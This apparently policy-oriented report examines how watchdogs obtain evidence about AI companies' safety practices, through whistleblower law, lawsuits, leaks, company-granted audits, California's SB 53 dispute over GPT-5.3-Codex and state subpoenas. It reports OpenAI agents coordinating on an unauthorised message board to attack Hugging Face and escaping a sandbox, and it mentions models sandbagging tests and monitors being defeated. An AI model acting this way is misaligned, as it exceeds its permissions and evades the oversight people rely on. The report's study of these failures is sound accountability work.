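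Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. The bill would protect current and former employees who take concerns to the federal government, including Congress (Senator Grassley's office, *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). Twenty-two groups wrote to the chairman of the Senate committee handling the bill to support it (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). The bill was still before that committee in June 2026 (Legisletter, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). If Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027, when the current term ends, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

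The European Union gives whistleblowers more protection. Its whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, accepts anonymous reports. The directive also protects people who go public, which could include telling a journalist or a watchdog, but usually only if they first reported to an authority and it didn't respond adequately. They can go public immediately if they reasonably believe that there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or that the authority would not deal with the problem or protect them from retaliation. An employee in San Francisco can report to the AI Office, but would probably struggle to enforce European protections against an American employer.

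### What lawsuits release

A court can compel people to answer questions they would not answer for a watchdog. Discovery includes depositions, in which witnesses testify under oath before the trial. Much of the evidence stays private, but what the lawyers show in open court usually becomes public.

Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a competitor, sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024, alleging that they had betrayed the company's nonprofit mission. OpenAI argued that Musk wanted to control and profit from the company himself, and Altman testified that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Safety procedures were a side issue that came up because Musk's lawyers wanted to show that Altman was untrustworthy.

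Murati's deposition was the most useful part of the trial for safety watchdogs. She testified that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board (Peters, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). A year earlier, *The OpenAI Files* could only quote a magazine's report that she had doubts about Altman. The deposition is first-hand testimony, under oath, about a specific statement that the company's legal department could confirm or contradict.

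It is still one person's account, and the court never had to decide whether it was true. On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). The verdict did not address the merits of Musk's claims (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Bloomberg Law reported that the case was heading to appeal.

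Court filings can also be useful without a trial. In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees submitted a brief in the case. Fortune (2025) reported that one of them, Todor Markov, said in a sworn declaration that Altman had lied to staff about how much he knew of certain company practices. Markov worked at Anthropic by then.

But lawsuits are an unreliable source for watchdogs. Lawyers choose the evidence that helps their client, and when it comes out has nothing to do with when the public needs it. Campbell, for example, described the India test more than three years after it happened. Lawsuits also reveal much more about companies whose opponents are determined to sue. Musk's case produced weeks of testimony about OpenAI, but a developer that nobody sues could have made the same mistakes without anyone outside finding out.

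Leaks depend less on a court's schedule. In April 2026, The New Yorker published an investigation of OpenAI based on memos by Ilya Sutskever, its former chief scientist, and more than 200 pages of notes that Dario Amodei took while he worked there, according to Tech Brew. These documents are better evidence than what people remember years later, but Sutskever and Amodei chose what to write down.

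### Grudges and partial views

Many of OpenAI's most prominent critics have reasons to want the company to look bad. Amodei runs Anthropic, and Leike went to work there after he resigned. Sutskever helped remove Altman as chief executive in 2023, but Altman returned within days. *The OpenAI Files* states that it received no funding or help from OpenAI's competitors. That disclosure covers only the publishers, and readers also need to know where the people the report quotes work now.

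A claim can be true even if its source has a conflict of interest. People who think a company is unsafe often leave it, and many then join a competitor they consider safer. Watchdogs should name the source's current employer and look for supporting evidence from someone with different interests.

Murati is a better witness than most in this respect. Particle's *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review* reports that she criticised Altman but had backed his return in 2023 because she feared the company would fall apart. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that she also accused Musk of "creating chaos" among OpenAI's executives, which someone who only wanted to help Musk win would have left out.

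Honest insiders can also be wrong because they saw only part of what happened. In 2024 an anonymous OpenAI employee told The Washington Post that the company had planned a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe, a remark that The Verge repeated. Companies often plan events before a product is ready, so it matters more whether OpenAI would have delayed the launch if the tests had gone badly, and the employee may not have known that.

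Watchdogs can reduce this problem by asking how the source knows and by concentrating on claims that someone could disprove. An email or a meeting record might settle whether the Deployment Safety Board reviewed a model before its release, but it couldn't settle whether Altman is "a person of low integrity," as Markov described him.

Cross-examination is another good check, because the other side's lawyers look for whatever the witness left out. OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to say that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI. A watchdog can do some of this itself by putting each allegation to the company before publication and including its reply. But Microsoft's denial showed why it shouldn't drop a claim just because the company denies it.

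Confidential sources are the hardest to check, since readers have to trust the publisher's judgement. A large newspaper has editors and lawyers who can question a reporter about an anonymous source, but The Midas Project had one employee when it published *The OpenAI Files*. A group that small is probably wise to use private conversations mainly as leads and to publish the claims it can support with documents or named witnesses.

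## The case for access granted by the company

A company can let a watchdog rerun a safety test, inspect its records and question its staff. An insider can tell the watchdog that a test went badly, but usually can't let it run the test again. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest argument for access granted by the company. It says outsiders cannot verify a developer's safety claims without secure access to unpublished information about the developer's technology and how it makes decisions.

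Brundage and colleagues want companies to publish more but don't think this would be enough. Published test results often leave out the exact conditions, and readers can't tell whether the company withheld worse results. Companies also have good reasons to keep some details secret, such as how they think someone might use a model to build a biological weapon. A developer may use its most dangerous model only internally, where people testing the public product won't see it. A capable model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which is hard to detect from its answers alone.

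There is some evidence that access makes models safer. Government testers at the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found problems that developers fixed before releasing the models.

Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other organisations that would benefit if companies had to admit more evaluators. But they know better than most people what companies let evaluators see.

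### What an audit would involve

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as "rigorous third-party verification" of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have "deep, secure access to non-public information", so a scorecard that uses only public documents doesn't qualify. Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. Evaluation is broader and includes judging how well the company manages risks under its own policies, the law and industry best practices.

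They want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and its decision-making. An auditor who studied only the public chatbot could correctly report that it was well controlled and miss a riskier model that staff use internally. The company might also loosen the chatbot's filters a week after the audit, or leave its weights easy to steal.

Few audits could cover all of this, so the paper proposes four levels of assurance, each adding to the access given at the previous level.

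| Level | Time | What the auditor sees | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, its written reasoning, an overview of its safeguards and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| Moderate | Months at least | Part of the models' inner workings, samples of training logs, records of decisions and past incidents, staff in several departments | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
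| High | Several years | All models and their weights, training data, internal messages about safety, any decision or relevant employee | Elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring system | Several million dollars a year |
| Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across the company, and its buildings at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

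At the limited level, auditors mostly take the company's word for what they can't test. They might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At the moderate level, auditors would repeat some of the company's tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one the public uses. They could catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but would still assume that the company wasn't actively deceiving them.

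Brundage and colleagues recommend the limited level as a minimum for all frontier developers and the moderate level as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026, they thought companies could already manage limited audits and would be ready for moderate ones by mid-2026. They considered the top two levels not yet feasible. They describe their cost figures as very uncertain.

Auditors could protect trade secrets by working at the company's offices, on its computers and under confidentiality agreements. The company could correct factual errors in a draft, but an arbitrator would settle disputes over what to cut. Directors would get the full report, and the public would get a summary that the auditor had approved as fair. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it.

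The proposed rules on independence resemble those in financial auditing. Lead auditors could not own shares in the company, and their firm could not depend on one client for much of its income. Auditors would have to keep consulting separate from auditing, and staff would have to wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. Payment could never depend on the result, and at the high level it would have to come from someone other than the company. Many of the people with the right skills hold shares in AI companies, so the rules would let them work on an audit if they disclosed their shares and someone else led it.

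### What evaluators have received

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues concluded that frontier AI auditing in this sense did not yet exist, although a few recent reviews had reached the limited level. Most evaluators used the same products as the public. A few could test models before release, but their access rarely began more than a few weeks ahead and sometimes only days ahead. Companies occasionally updated a model during the test, which made the earlier results useless. Many also declined to promise to keep the evaluators' questions out of their training data. Training on those questions would spoil them for future tests.

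Evaluators rarely, if ever, saw training data or even basic documents about how a company had trained a model. Their contract terms were mostly confidential, and Google DeepMind generally didn't name the outsiders it worked with. The paper found no outside assessment of any frontier developer's safety culture. Some of these findings come from the authors' own experience, so readers can't check all of them.

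Access has improved for at least one evaluator, METR. In an earlier forum post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR described its testing with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal and said it had no formal arrangements or access commitments.

By October 2025, METR was reviewing a report in which Anthropic argued that its Opus 4 model posed little risk of sabotage, partly because the model could not reliably hide its reasoning and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR read the unredacted report and agreed with Anthropic's overall assessment. It could also tell the public whether the redactions in the published version were reasonable. People who read only the public version can't judge this, because they can't tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides something embarrassing.

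AI companies gave METR more access in 2026. One METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's list of publications. For a report in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' step-by-step reasoning and review unpublished evidence about how well the companies controlled their agents. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company could then approve the unpublished evidence that METR wanted to use.

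METR takes no payment for assessing risks, but companies do give it access to their models and free use that would otherwise be expensive.

### The Hugging Face investigation

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the clearest account of how a company sets the terms of access. It covers the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI at first planned a two-day visit at the end of July. After the investigators asked how OpenAI had assembled the data and pointed out gaps, the company invited them back twice in August to fill those gaps.

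The investigators spent a total of six days on site and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators saw no sign that it had. They estimated they had seen slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the unauthorised message board where the agents had planned the attack. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and roughly 700 had joined the attack. Nobody could have worked out these numbers from a system card, and a single employee with only partial information might not have known them either.

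OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and the agreement limited it to how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation* lists the questions this excluded: whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, how well OpenAI had investigated it, and whether its planned fixes were any good. A watchdog checking OpenAI's safety promises would have started with these questions. METR's report therefore contains much more about the agents than about the company.

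OpenAI also had considerable control over the text. METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could cut any other information that wasn't public. METR's private report to the company had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published text, so METR had to paraphrase others. OpenAI removed some figures and some details about how it had trained the main model involved. It also commented on the draft, and METR changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

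METR reduced the damage by telling readers about these limits. A statement at the front of the report says that OpenAI cut nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. There is also little sign that OpenAI delayed the report, which METR published ten days after the last visit.

METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, which is within the paper's estimate for the cost of an entire limited audit. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse it. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that same model. METR found no case of the model lying in its analysis but could not rule it out, and says the model made other errors that the investigators took a while to notice.

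### The risk of losing access

The main objection to access granted by the company is that the company can stop inviting a watchdog that criticises it, so the watchdog may soften its report. Brundage and colleagues, who favour access, raise the same concern about current evaluators.

METR's report contains unusually direct evidence for the objection. METR says that its work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that it was "consciously aware" its report might discourage them from bringing in outsiders after future incidents. It admits that this concern affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report, though it stands by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but readers can't tell what it would have written without that concern.

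A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blamed OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested that Congress or the states might have to require this after serious incidents. METR has since asked for more than OpenAI gave it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models and analyse their training data.

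METR's record also provides some evidence against the objection. It published its findings about weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026 and a review of another Anthropic risk report in May, so Anthropic evidently didn't end METR's access for finding problems. A company that wants to fix its security has good reason to invite back the people who found the weaknesses. But METR's published reviews have mostly concerned models and technical safeguards, and a company may be less welcoming to an outsider who finds that its executives ignored a safety rule.

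Companies can also avoid bad reports by never inviting assessors in. The paper describes Meta, Mistral and xAI as less consistent in working with outside assessors, and its authors knew of no outside tests of Chinese models before release. Meta has since taken part in METR's May report, but each company still decides whether to participate, so the public may learn the most about companies with little to hide.

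### Contracts and money

A contract can prevent some of this. It could guarantee the evaluator's right to publish its conclusions, limit redactions to a short list of secrets and send disputes to an arbitrator. In December 2025, METR, Transluce and other evaluators formed the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on common standards. Its first standard requires evaluators to disclose any limits on their access and on what they can publish. If most evaluators insisted on the same terms, a company would have more trouble finding one that accepted weaker terms. But a company that signs a contract for one evaluation can still refuse the next one.

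Longer stays inside the company could help too. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei committed his company to admitting embedded evaluators, who work inside a company alongside its staff, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. An evaluator present while the company decides whether to release a model might notice a skipped test while there is still time to run it. Transluce's planned six weeks at OpenAI are much longer than METR's six days, but OpenAI still decides much of what the assessors can see, as Mother Jones objected. Embedded staff may also come to like the people they are checking. The paper's waiting periods, and its call for auditors to disclose financial and advisory ties, are partly meant to limit bias from familiarity.

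Money is another source of pressure. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers could pay for audits, or that a regulator or industry body could collect money from developers and pay auditors from a common pool. An insurer would have a strong reason to want an accurate report, since it would pay for the damage if the auditor missed something. But there is little evidence on how well these arrangements work, and the paper doesn't recommend a particular one.

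Pooled funding would probably help auditors that charge fees, and it could pay for computing that evaluators now get free from the companies. But METR, which takes no fee from OpenAI, would still need the company to give it access.

### Audits required by law

Only a law can compel a company to admit an auditor. Illinois requires annual independent audits, but the other two states with frontier AI laws, California and New York, do not, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to get outside evaluations, but only if they can find qualified assessors.

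Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law's main requirements, which include publishing a safety framework and following it. Neither the company nor the auditor can have a financial interest in the other. The company can pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result.

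The company must show the auditor all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything it has published under the act. It can require the auditor to read this material at its offices and can forbid note-taking. The access rule doesn't specifically mention interviewing staff or testing models, so a company might argue that it only has to show the auditor documents.

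SB 315 requires companies to tell the public far more than OpenAI had to tell METR's readers. The auditor must say whether the company substantially complied, describe any serious departures from the requirements, and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a copy with "appropriate redactions". As in California, the company can redact trade secrets and security details but generally has to justify the redactions, and it can't withhold the whole report just because the conclusions are embarrassing.

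SB 315 still leaves the company in a strong position. The company chooses the auditor, and nothing in the audit rules stops it from hiring a different one the next year. It makes the first decision about what to redact, and even the state receives only a redacted copy. It also writes the framework that the auditor checks it against, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily.

Other recent measures are weaker. In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord that provides for an external auditor, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so the government can't enforce it in court. California's AB 1405 concerns a state registry of AI auditors, which could help developers find an auditor but doesn't oblige them to hire one.

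The technology industry group CCIA has argued that there aren't yet enough credible independent auditors, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. This worry is fair, since Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. They put METR's staff at about 21 to 50 and Apollo Research's at 15 to 20. But they think evaluators could probably cover the industry at the lower levels of assurance by drawing on academics and large professional firms. SB 315 applies only to the biggest developers and mainly requires a check of compliance, so the shortage may be manageable by 2028. It would be much more serious if a state required the high level of assurance, because a single audit would then occupy a lead auditor and many subcontractors for years.

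## Whether public evidence can prove a broken safety promise

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs software, on 5 February 2026. Within days The Midas Project alleged that the release broke SB 53, the California law that makes large developers follow their own safety frameworks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the case could become the law's first test. The group bases its allegation on a comparison of OpenAI's framework with the model's system card, and both are public, so this should be a favorable case for proving a broken promise from public documents.

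### What OpenAI had promised

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model High or Critical when it reaches certain levels of dangerous capability. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale hacking, for example by automating entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A table lists the risks of each level next to the safeguards.

For a model rated High in cybersecurity, the safeguards column includes protections "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". The entry has no further condition. A misaligned model works against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. These safeguards protect OpenAI from its model while employees use it.

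The risk column does include a condition, long-range autonomy, which is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI wrote there that a model able to get around its monitoring or its sandboxes (isolated test environments) could undermine the company's control of every other risk "in conjunction with" this autonomy. The two sides disagree about whether the condition also limits the safeguards column.

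### The allegation and OpenAI's reply

In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but couldn't rule it out. Sam Altman was less guarded on X, where he wrote that this was OpenAI's first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026).

In the system card, OpenAI also wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous and could give the impression that every model rated High in cybersecurity needed misalignment safeguards for internal use. It said it had meant to require them only when the model also had long-range autonomy, and it promised to clarify this in future versions.

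The Midas Project argued that this was not what the framework said. OpenAI had rated the model High, which the group said triggered a requirement for misalignment safeguards. OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place, which the group said broke SB 53. The group added that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also said OpenAI should have fixed any unclear wording before the release. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets a company choose its own plan and change it when necessary.

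OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53." A spokesperson said the model had completed the company's full testing and governance process. Proxy tests, which measure related skills because no direct test exists, had not shown long-range autonomy. Internal experts had confirmed this, including the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders who oversee the framework. On OpenAI's reading, the extra safeguards were therefore not required.

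Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, replied on X that OpenAI seemed to be calling the criteria ambiguous "rather than admit they didn't follow their plan or update it before the release". He had read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. Fortune later changed its headline and moved OpenAI's statement higher in the story to make clear that the company disputes the allegation.

### How ambiguous the wording was

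OpenAI's reading has some support in the framework, under which the company chooses safeguards by first working out how a risk could plausibly come about. If only models with long-range autonomy can escape OpenAI's controls, a model without that autonomy may not need the safeguards.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong from before the dispute, concluded that a High cybersecurity rating would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards, but that the framework was unclear and long-range autonomy might be the crucial capability. The post calls OpenAI "very untrustworthy" on safety, so it wasn't written to help the company. But it also describes cybersecurity as the only category that clearly triggers these safeguards, which is closer to The Midas Project's reading.

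The rest of the framework mostly supports the watchdog's reading. Under another table, a model with long-range autonomy and a High rating in any category might need a report on misalignment safeguards. That would already cover a model with long-range autonomy and a High cybersecurity rating, so the separate entry for cybersecurity adds little if OpenAI's reading is right.

The framework also lists a lack of autonomy among the arguments OpenAI could use to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient. This suggests that OpenAI should have made the argument within the safeguards process, where the Safety Advisory Group would review it, rather than using it to skip that process. But the list is only illustrative, and OpenAI might answer that the group had judged the model's autonomy anyway.

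The plain text therefore supports The Midas Project's reading better than OpenAI's, though not conclusively. The watchdog's own later account, Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler also found the wording unambiguous. But the framework leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion. It calls the safeguards "guidelines" and lets OpenAI's leadership reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) had argued months earlier, in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, that the framework doesn't commit OpenAI to any particular practice for reducing risk.

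The timing is more damaging to OpenAI than the wording. OpenAI published its note with the model, so it knew by release day that readers could take the framework to require the safeguards. As Johnston and Calvin both pointed out, it could have published a corrected framework before releasing the model.

### What the documents could not settle

OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and no agreed threshold, so it relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of tasks that a model performs by typing commands into a computer.

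GPT-5.3-Codex's other results are mixed. It completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that this suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had early access, saw the model still making progress on hard hacking tasks after tens of hours. But the model solved none of the challenges that Irregular, a security firm, used to test whether it could plan and carry out multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints.

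OpenAI also treated uncertainty inconsistently. It rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of skill, but it decided against the misalignment safeguards because it had no evidence of long-range autonomy. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about hacking, it would probably have applied the safeguards. A reader can see this inconsistency without inside information, though it doesn't show that the model was autonomous.

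| Question | What public documents show | What might settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI rate the model High in cybersecurity? | Yes, as a precaution | Already settled |
| Does the safeguards column mention autonomy? | No | Already settled |
| When did OpenAI publish its narrower reading? | With the model, about ten months after the framework | Already settled |
| Is that what OpenAI meant when it wrote the framework? | Only OpenAI's word | Drafts and internal messages from early 2025 |
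| Did the model lack long-range autonomy? | Mixed results and no agreed threshold | Full test results, or new tests by outsiders |
| Why did the Safety Advisory Group agree? | Only its conclusion | Its records, or testimony from members |
| Was internal use "large-scale"? | Staff used the model, but OpenAI gave no figures | Usage records |

OpenAI came close to admitting that it had not met the standard for these safeguards. It had been monitoring its employees' use of such models for five months, but not in real time. In the system card, OpenAI concedes that this monitoring would not prevent harm well enough for a formal safeguards report on internal use. The two sides therefore mostly agree about what OpenAI did, and their dispute is about whether it had to do more.

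An employee could know much of what is missing, which is a good argument for using inside sources. Under the framework, staff can request a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, subject to limits for very sensitive information. An employee who had never attended a meeting could therefore learn what the group had advised. Passing that information to The Midas Project would still be legally risky.

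Access granted by the company was less useful in this case, at least in the form OpenAI allowed. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute also tested the model before its release. Apollo found it unusually good at sabotage when told to attempt it, though it rarely deceived anyone without being told to. The published results cover the model and its defences against misuse, but not whether OpenAI had followed its framework. Checking that was not these evaluators' job, though an auditor with access to records of decisions could have done it.

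### Which framework the law covers

Even a proven breach of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework might not violate California's SB 53. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* states that it is the company's framework under that law. It describes the Preparedness Framework as the company's own approach to the most serious risks, which sometimes goes beyond what the law requires.

It is unclear whether the Frontier Governance Framework already applied in February 2026. In its reply, as Nolan reported it, OpenAI defended its reading of the Preparedness Framework and didn't argue that The Midas Project had chosen the wrong document. If the Frontier Governance Framework did apply, The Midas Project would have had a much harder case to make, because in that document OpenAI promises "appropriate" measures that keep risks at acceptable levels and describes most of its danger levels for loss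 of control as exploratory.

Anthropic similarly published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 just before the law took effect and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document, according to Gallagher. It is reasonable to keep some promises voluntary, because a company that faces penalties for every broken promise may stop making ambitious ones. But a watchdog then has to find out which promises are legally binding before it can allege a violation, and the promises the public knows best may not be binding.

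### Other allegations

Gallagher also describes a case from the same month. Google's framework promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". On 12 February, Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of its Gemini 3 model, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google said the mode ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that it had done more safety tests. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model. Public evidence establishes the scores and dates, but only Google knows which model Deep Think was running on.

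xAI made a promise that outsiders could check more easily. Its August 2025 framework barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply to a coding model. This happened before SB 53 took effect, so it couldn't have broken that law, but the number leaves xAI far less room for argument than OpenAI had. A watchdog is much more likely to prove a breach from public documents if the company promised something measurable. Companies that write their own frameworks may well notice this too.

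### What happened after the complaint

The Attorney General's office told Fortune in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws on AI but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The Midas Project therefore couldn't tell whether anyone was looking into its complaint. Gallagher thinks SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation will hardly deter OpenAI, which investors then valued at $730 billion. That is probably true of the penalty alone, but a court finding that OpenAI had broken its safety promises might hurt the company far more by driving away customers and damaging trust.

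The dispute resumed in July, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its own red lines* that the models had operated independently for days. Johnston argued that they clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were now. The question is a strong one for the July models, because they would have needed the safeguards on OpenAI's own reading. It has little bearing on GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model.

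Johnston, Calvin and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network also thought the attack might have reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems, though Johnston acknowledged that the flaws the models used might not have been severe enough. A model can also qualify by carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal, but outsiders could argue for months about what counts as new. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the threshold but promised a technical report.

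In July, Nolan quoted a passage on Critical models that matches the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI apparently hadn't rewritten that part by then. Nolan also called the framework voluntary, whereas the February story had treated its commitments as binding under California law.

### What a state can demand

OpenAI can ignore a watchdog's request for the Safety Advisory Group's records, but a subpoena from a state attorney general is much harder to ignore. OpenAI received at least three subpoenas from states in 2026.

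The earliest investigation began in June, when several states jointly demanded information from OpenAI about the safety of ChatGPT's users, according to *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026). It had nothing to do with safety frameworks. OpenAI had faced criticism over ChatGPT's conversations with people who were considering suicide or planning crimes. The company said it would respond "constructively" and that it already had protections in place.

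After the Hugging Face attack, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues wrote to Altman. They asked OpenAI to preserve evidence, protect employees who reported wrongdoing and stop the kind of hacking tests that had led to the attack. Because the letter wasn't a subpoena, OpenAI didn't have to hand over anything. But the attorneys general warned that destroying evidence could lead to court sanctions if they later sued.

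Alabama went further on 20 August with its Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007*, which makes 16 demands under the state's law against deceptive trade practices. OpenAI had until 14 September to describe every safety measure it used in the tests, produce its policies for safe testing, and disclose any other incident in which its models had broken into a computer system. It also had to provide something a watchdog cannot get from a company's press office, a sworn statement that the search was complete and that OpenAI had withheld only legally privileged material, which it had to list.

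One of Alabama's demands could make life harder for insiders. The state wants OpenAI to name every employee who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model test, and to produce the related documents. Investigators need to know whom to interview, but OpenAI would have to compile the list, and an employee who complained quietly might not want to be on it.

California served its own subpoena around the beginning of October. The state's Department of Justice described it as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving OpenAI and its models. In its announcement, the department said it monitors AI companies' compliance with California law but didn't mention SB 53. The lawsuit that followed in November concerns the Hugging Face attack, so it may never resolve the argument about GPT-5.3-Codex.

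California would not have learned of the attack through SB 53 alone. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law's reporting duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. The duty also excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. California learned of the attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed it, and the state then used its general powers to investigate.

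The public can't always rely on states for evidence either. An attorney general chooses which cases to pursue, and the documents a company hands over may stay in the investigators' files unless a lawsuit makes them public. California could demand the Safety Advisory Group's records on GPT-5.3-Codex and the early drafts of the framework, and The Midas Project might still never see them.

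## How watchdogs in other industries get their information

Watchdogs in older industries can sometimes get information without an insider, a lawsuit or an invitation. Brundage and colleagues argue that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. Four factors help explain the difference: what outsiders can get without the company's consent, who pays for the check, who controls publication, and what happens to a company that misstates the facts.

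### Consumer products

Consumer groups can buy the products they test from shops at the normal price, as the American nonprofit Consumer Reports does. The manufacturer doesn't know the buyer is a tester, so it can't supply a specially prepared product. Consumer Reports' members and donors pay for the tests. It accepts no advertising and publishes the results without asking manufacturers for permission.

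A tester doesn't need much money. In 2004, two 14-year-old girls in New Zealand measured the vitamin C in fruit drinks for a school science project and found hardly any in Ribena, a blackcurrant drink. The label on its cartons listed 7 milligrams per 100 millilitres. The girls couldn't punish the company themselves, but New Zealand's Commerce Commission took up the case and found no detectable vitamin C in the cartons. In 2007 the manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, pleaded guilty to 15 charges and was fined NZ$217,500.

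Testers make mistakes too. In January 2007, Consumer Reports announced that 10 of 12 infant car seats had failed its crash tests. It withdrew the report two weeks later, because side-impact tests meant to simulate a crash at 38 miles per hour had simulated one at about 70. The federal road safety agency had found the error by testing the same seats, which it could do because anyone could buy them.

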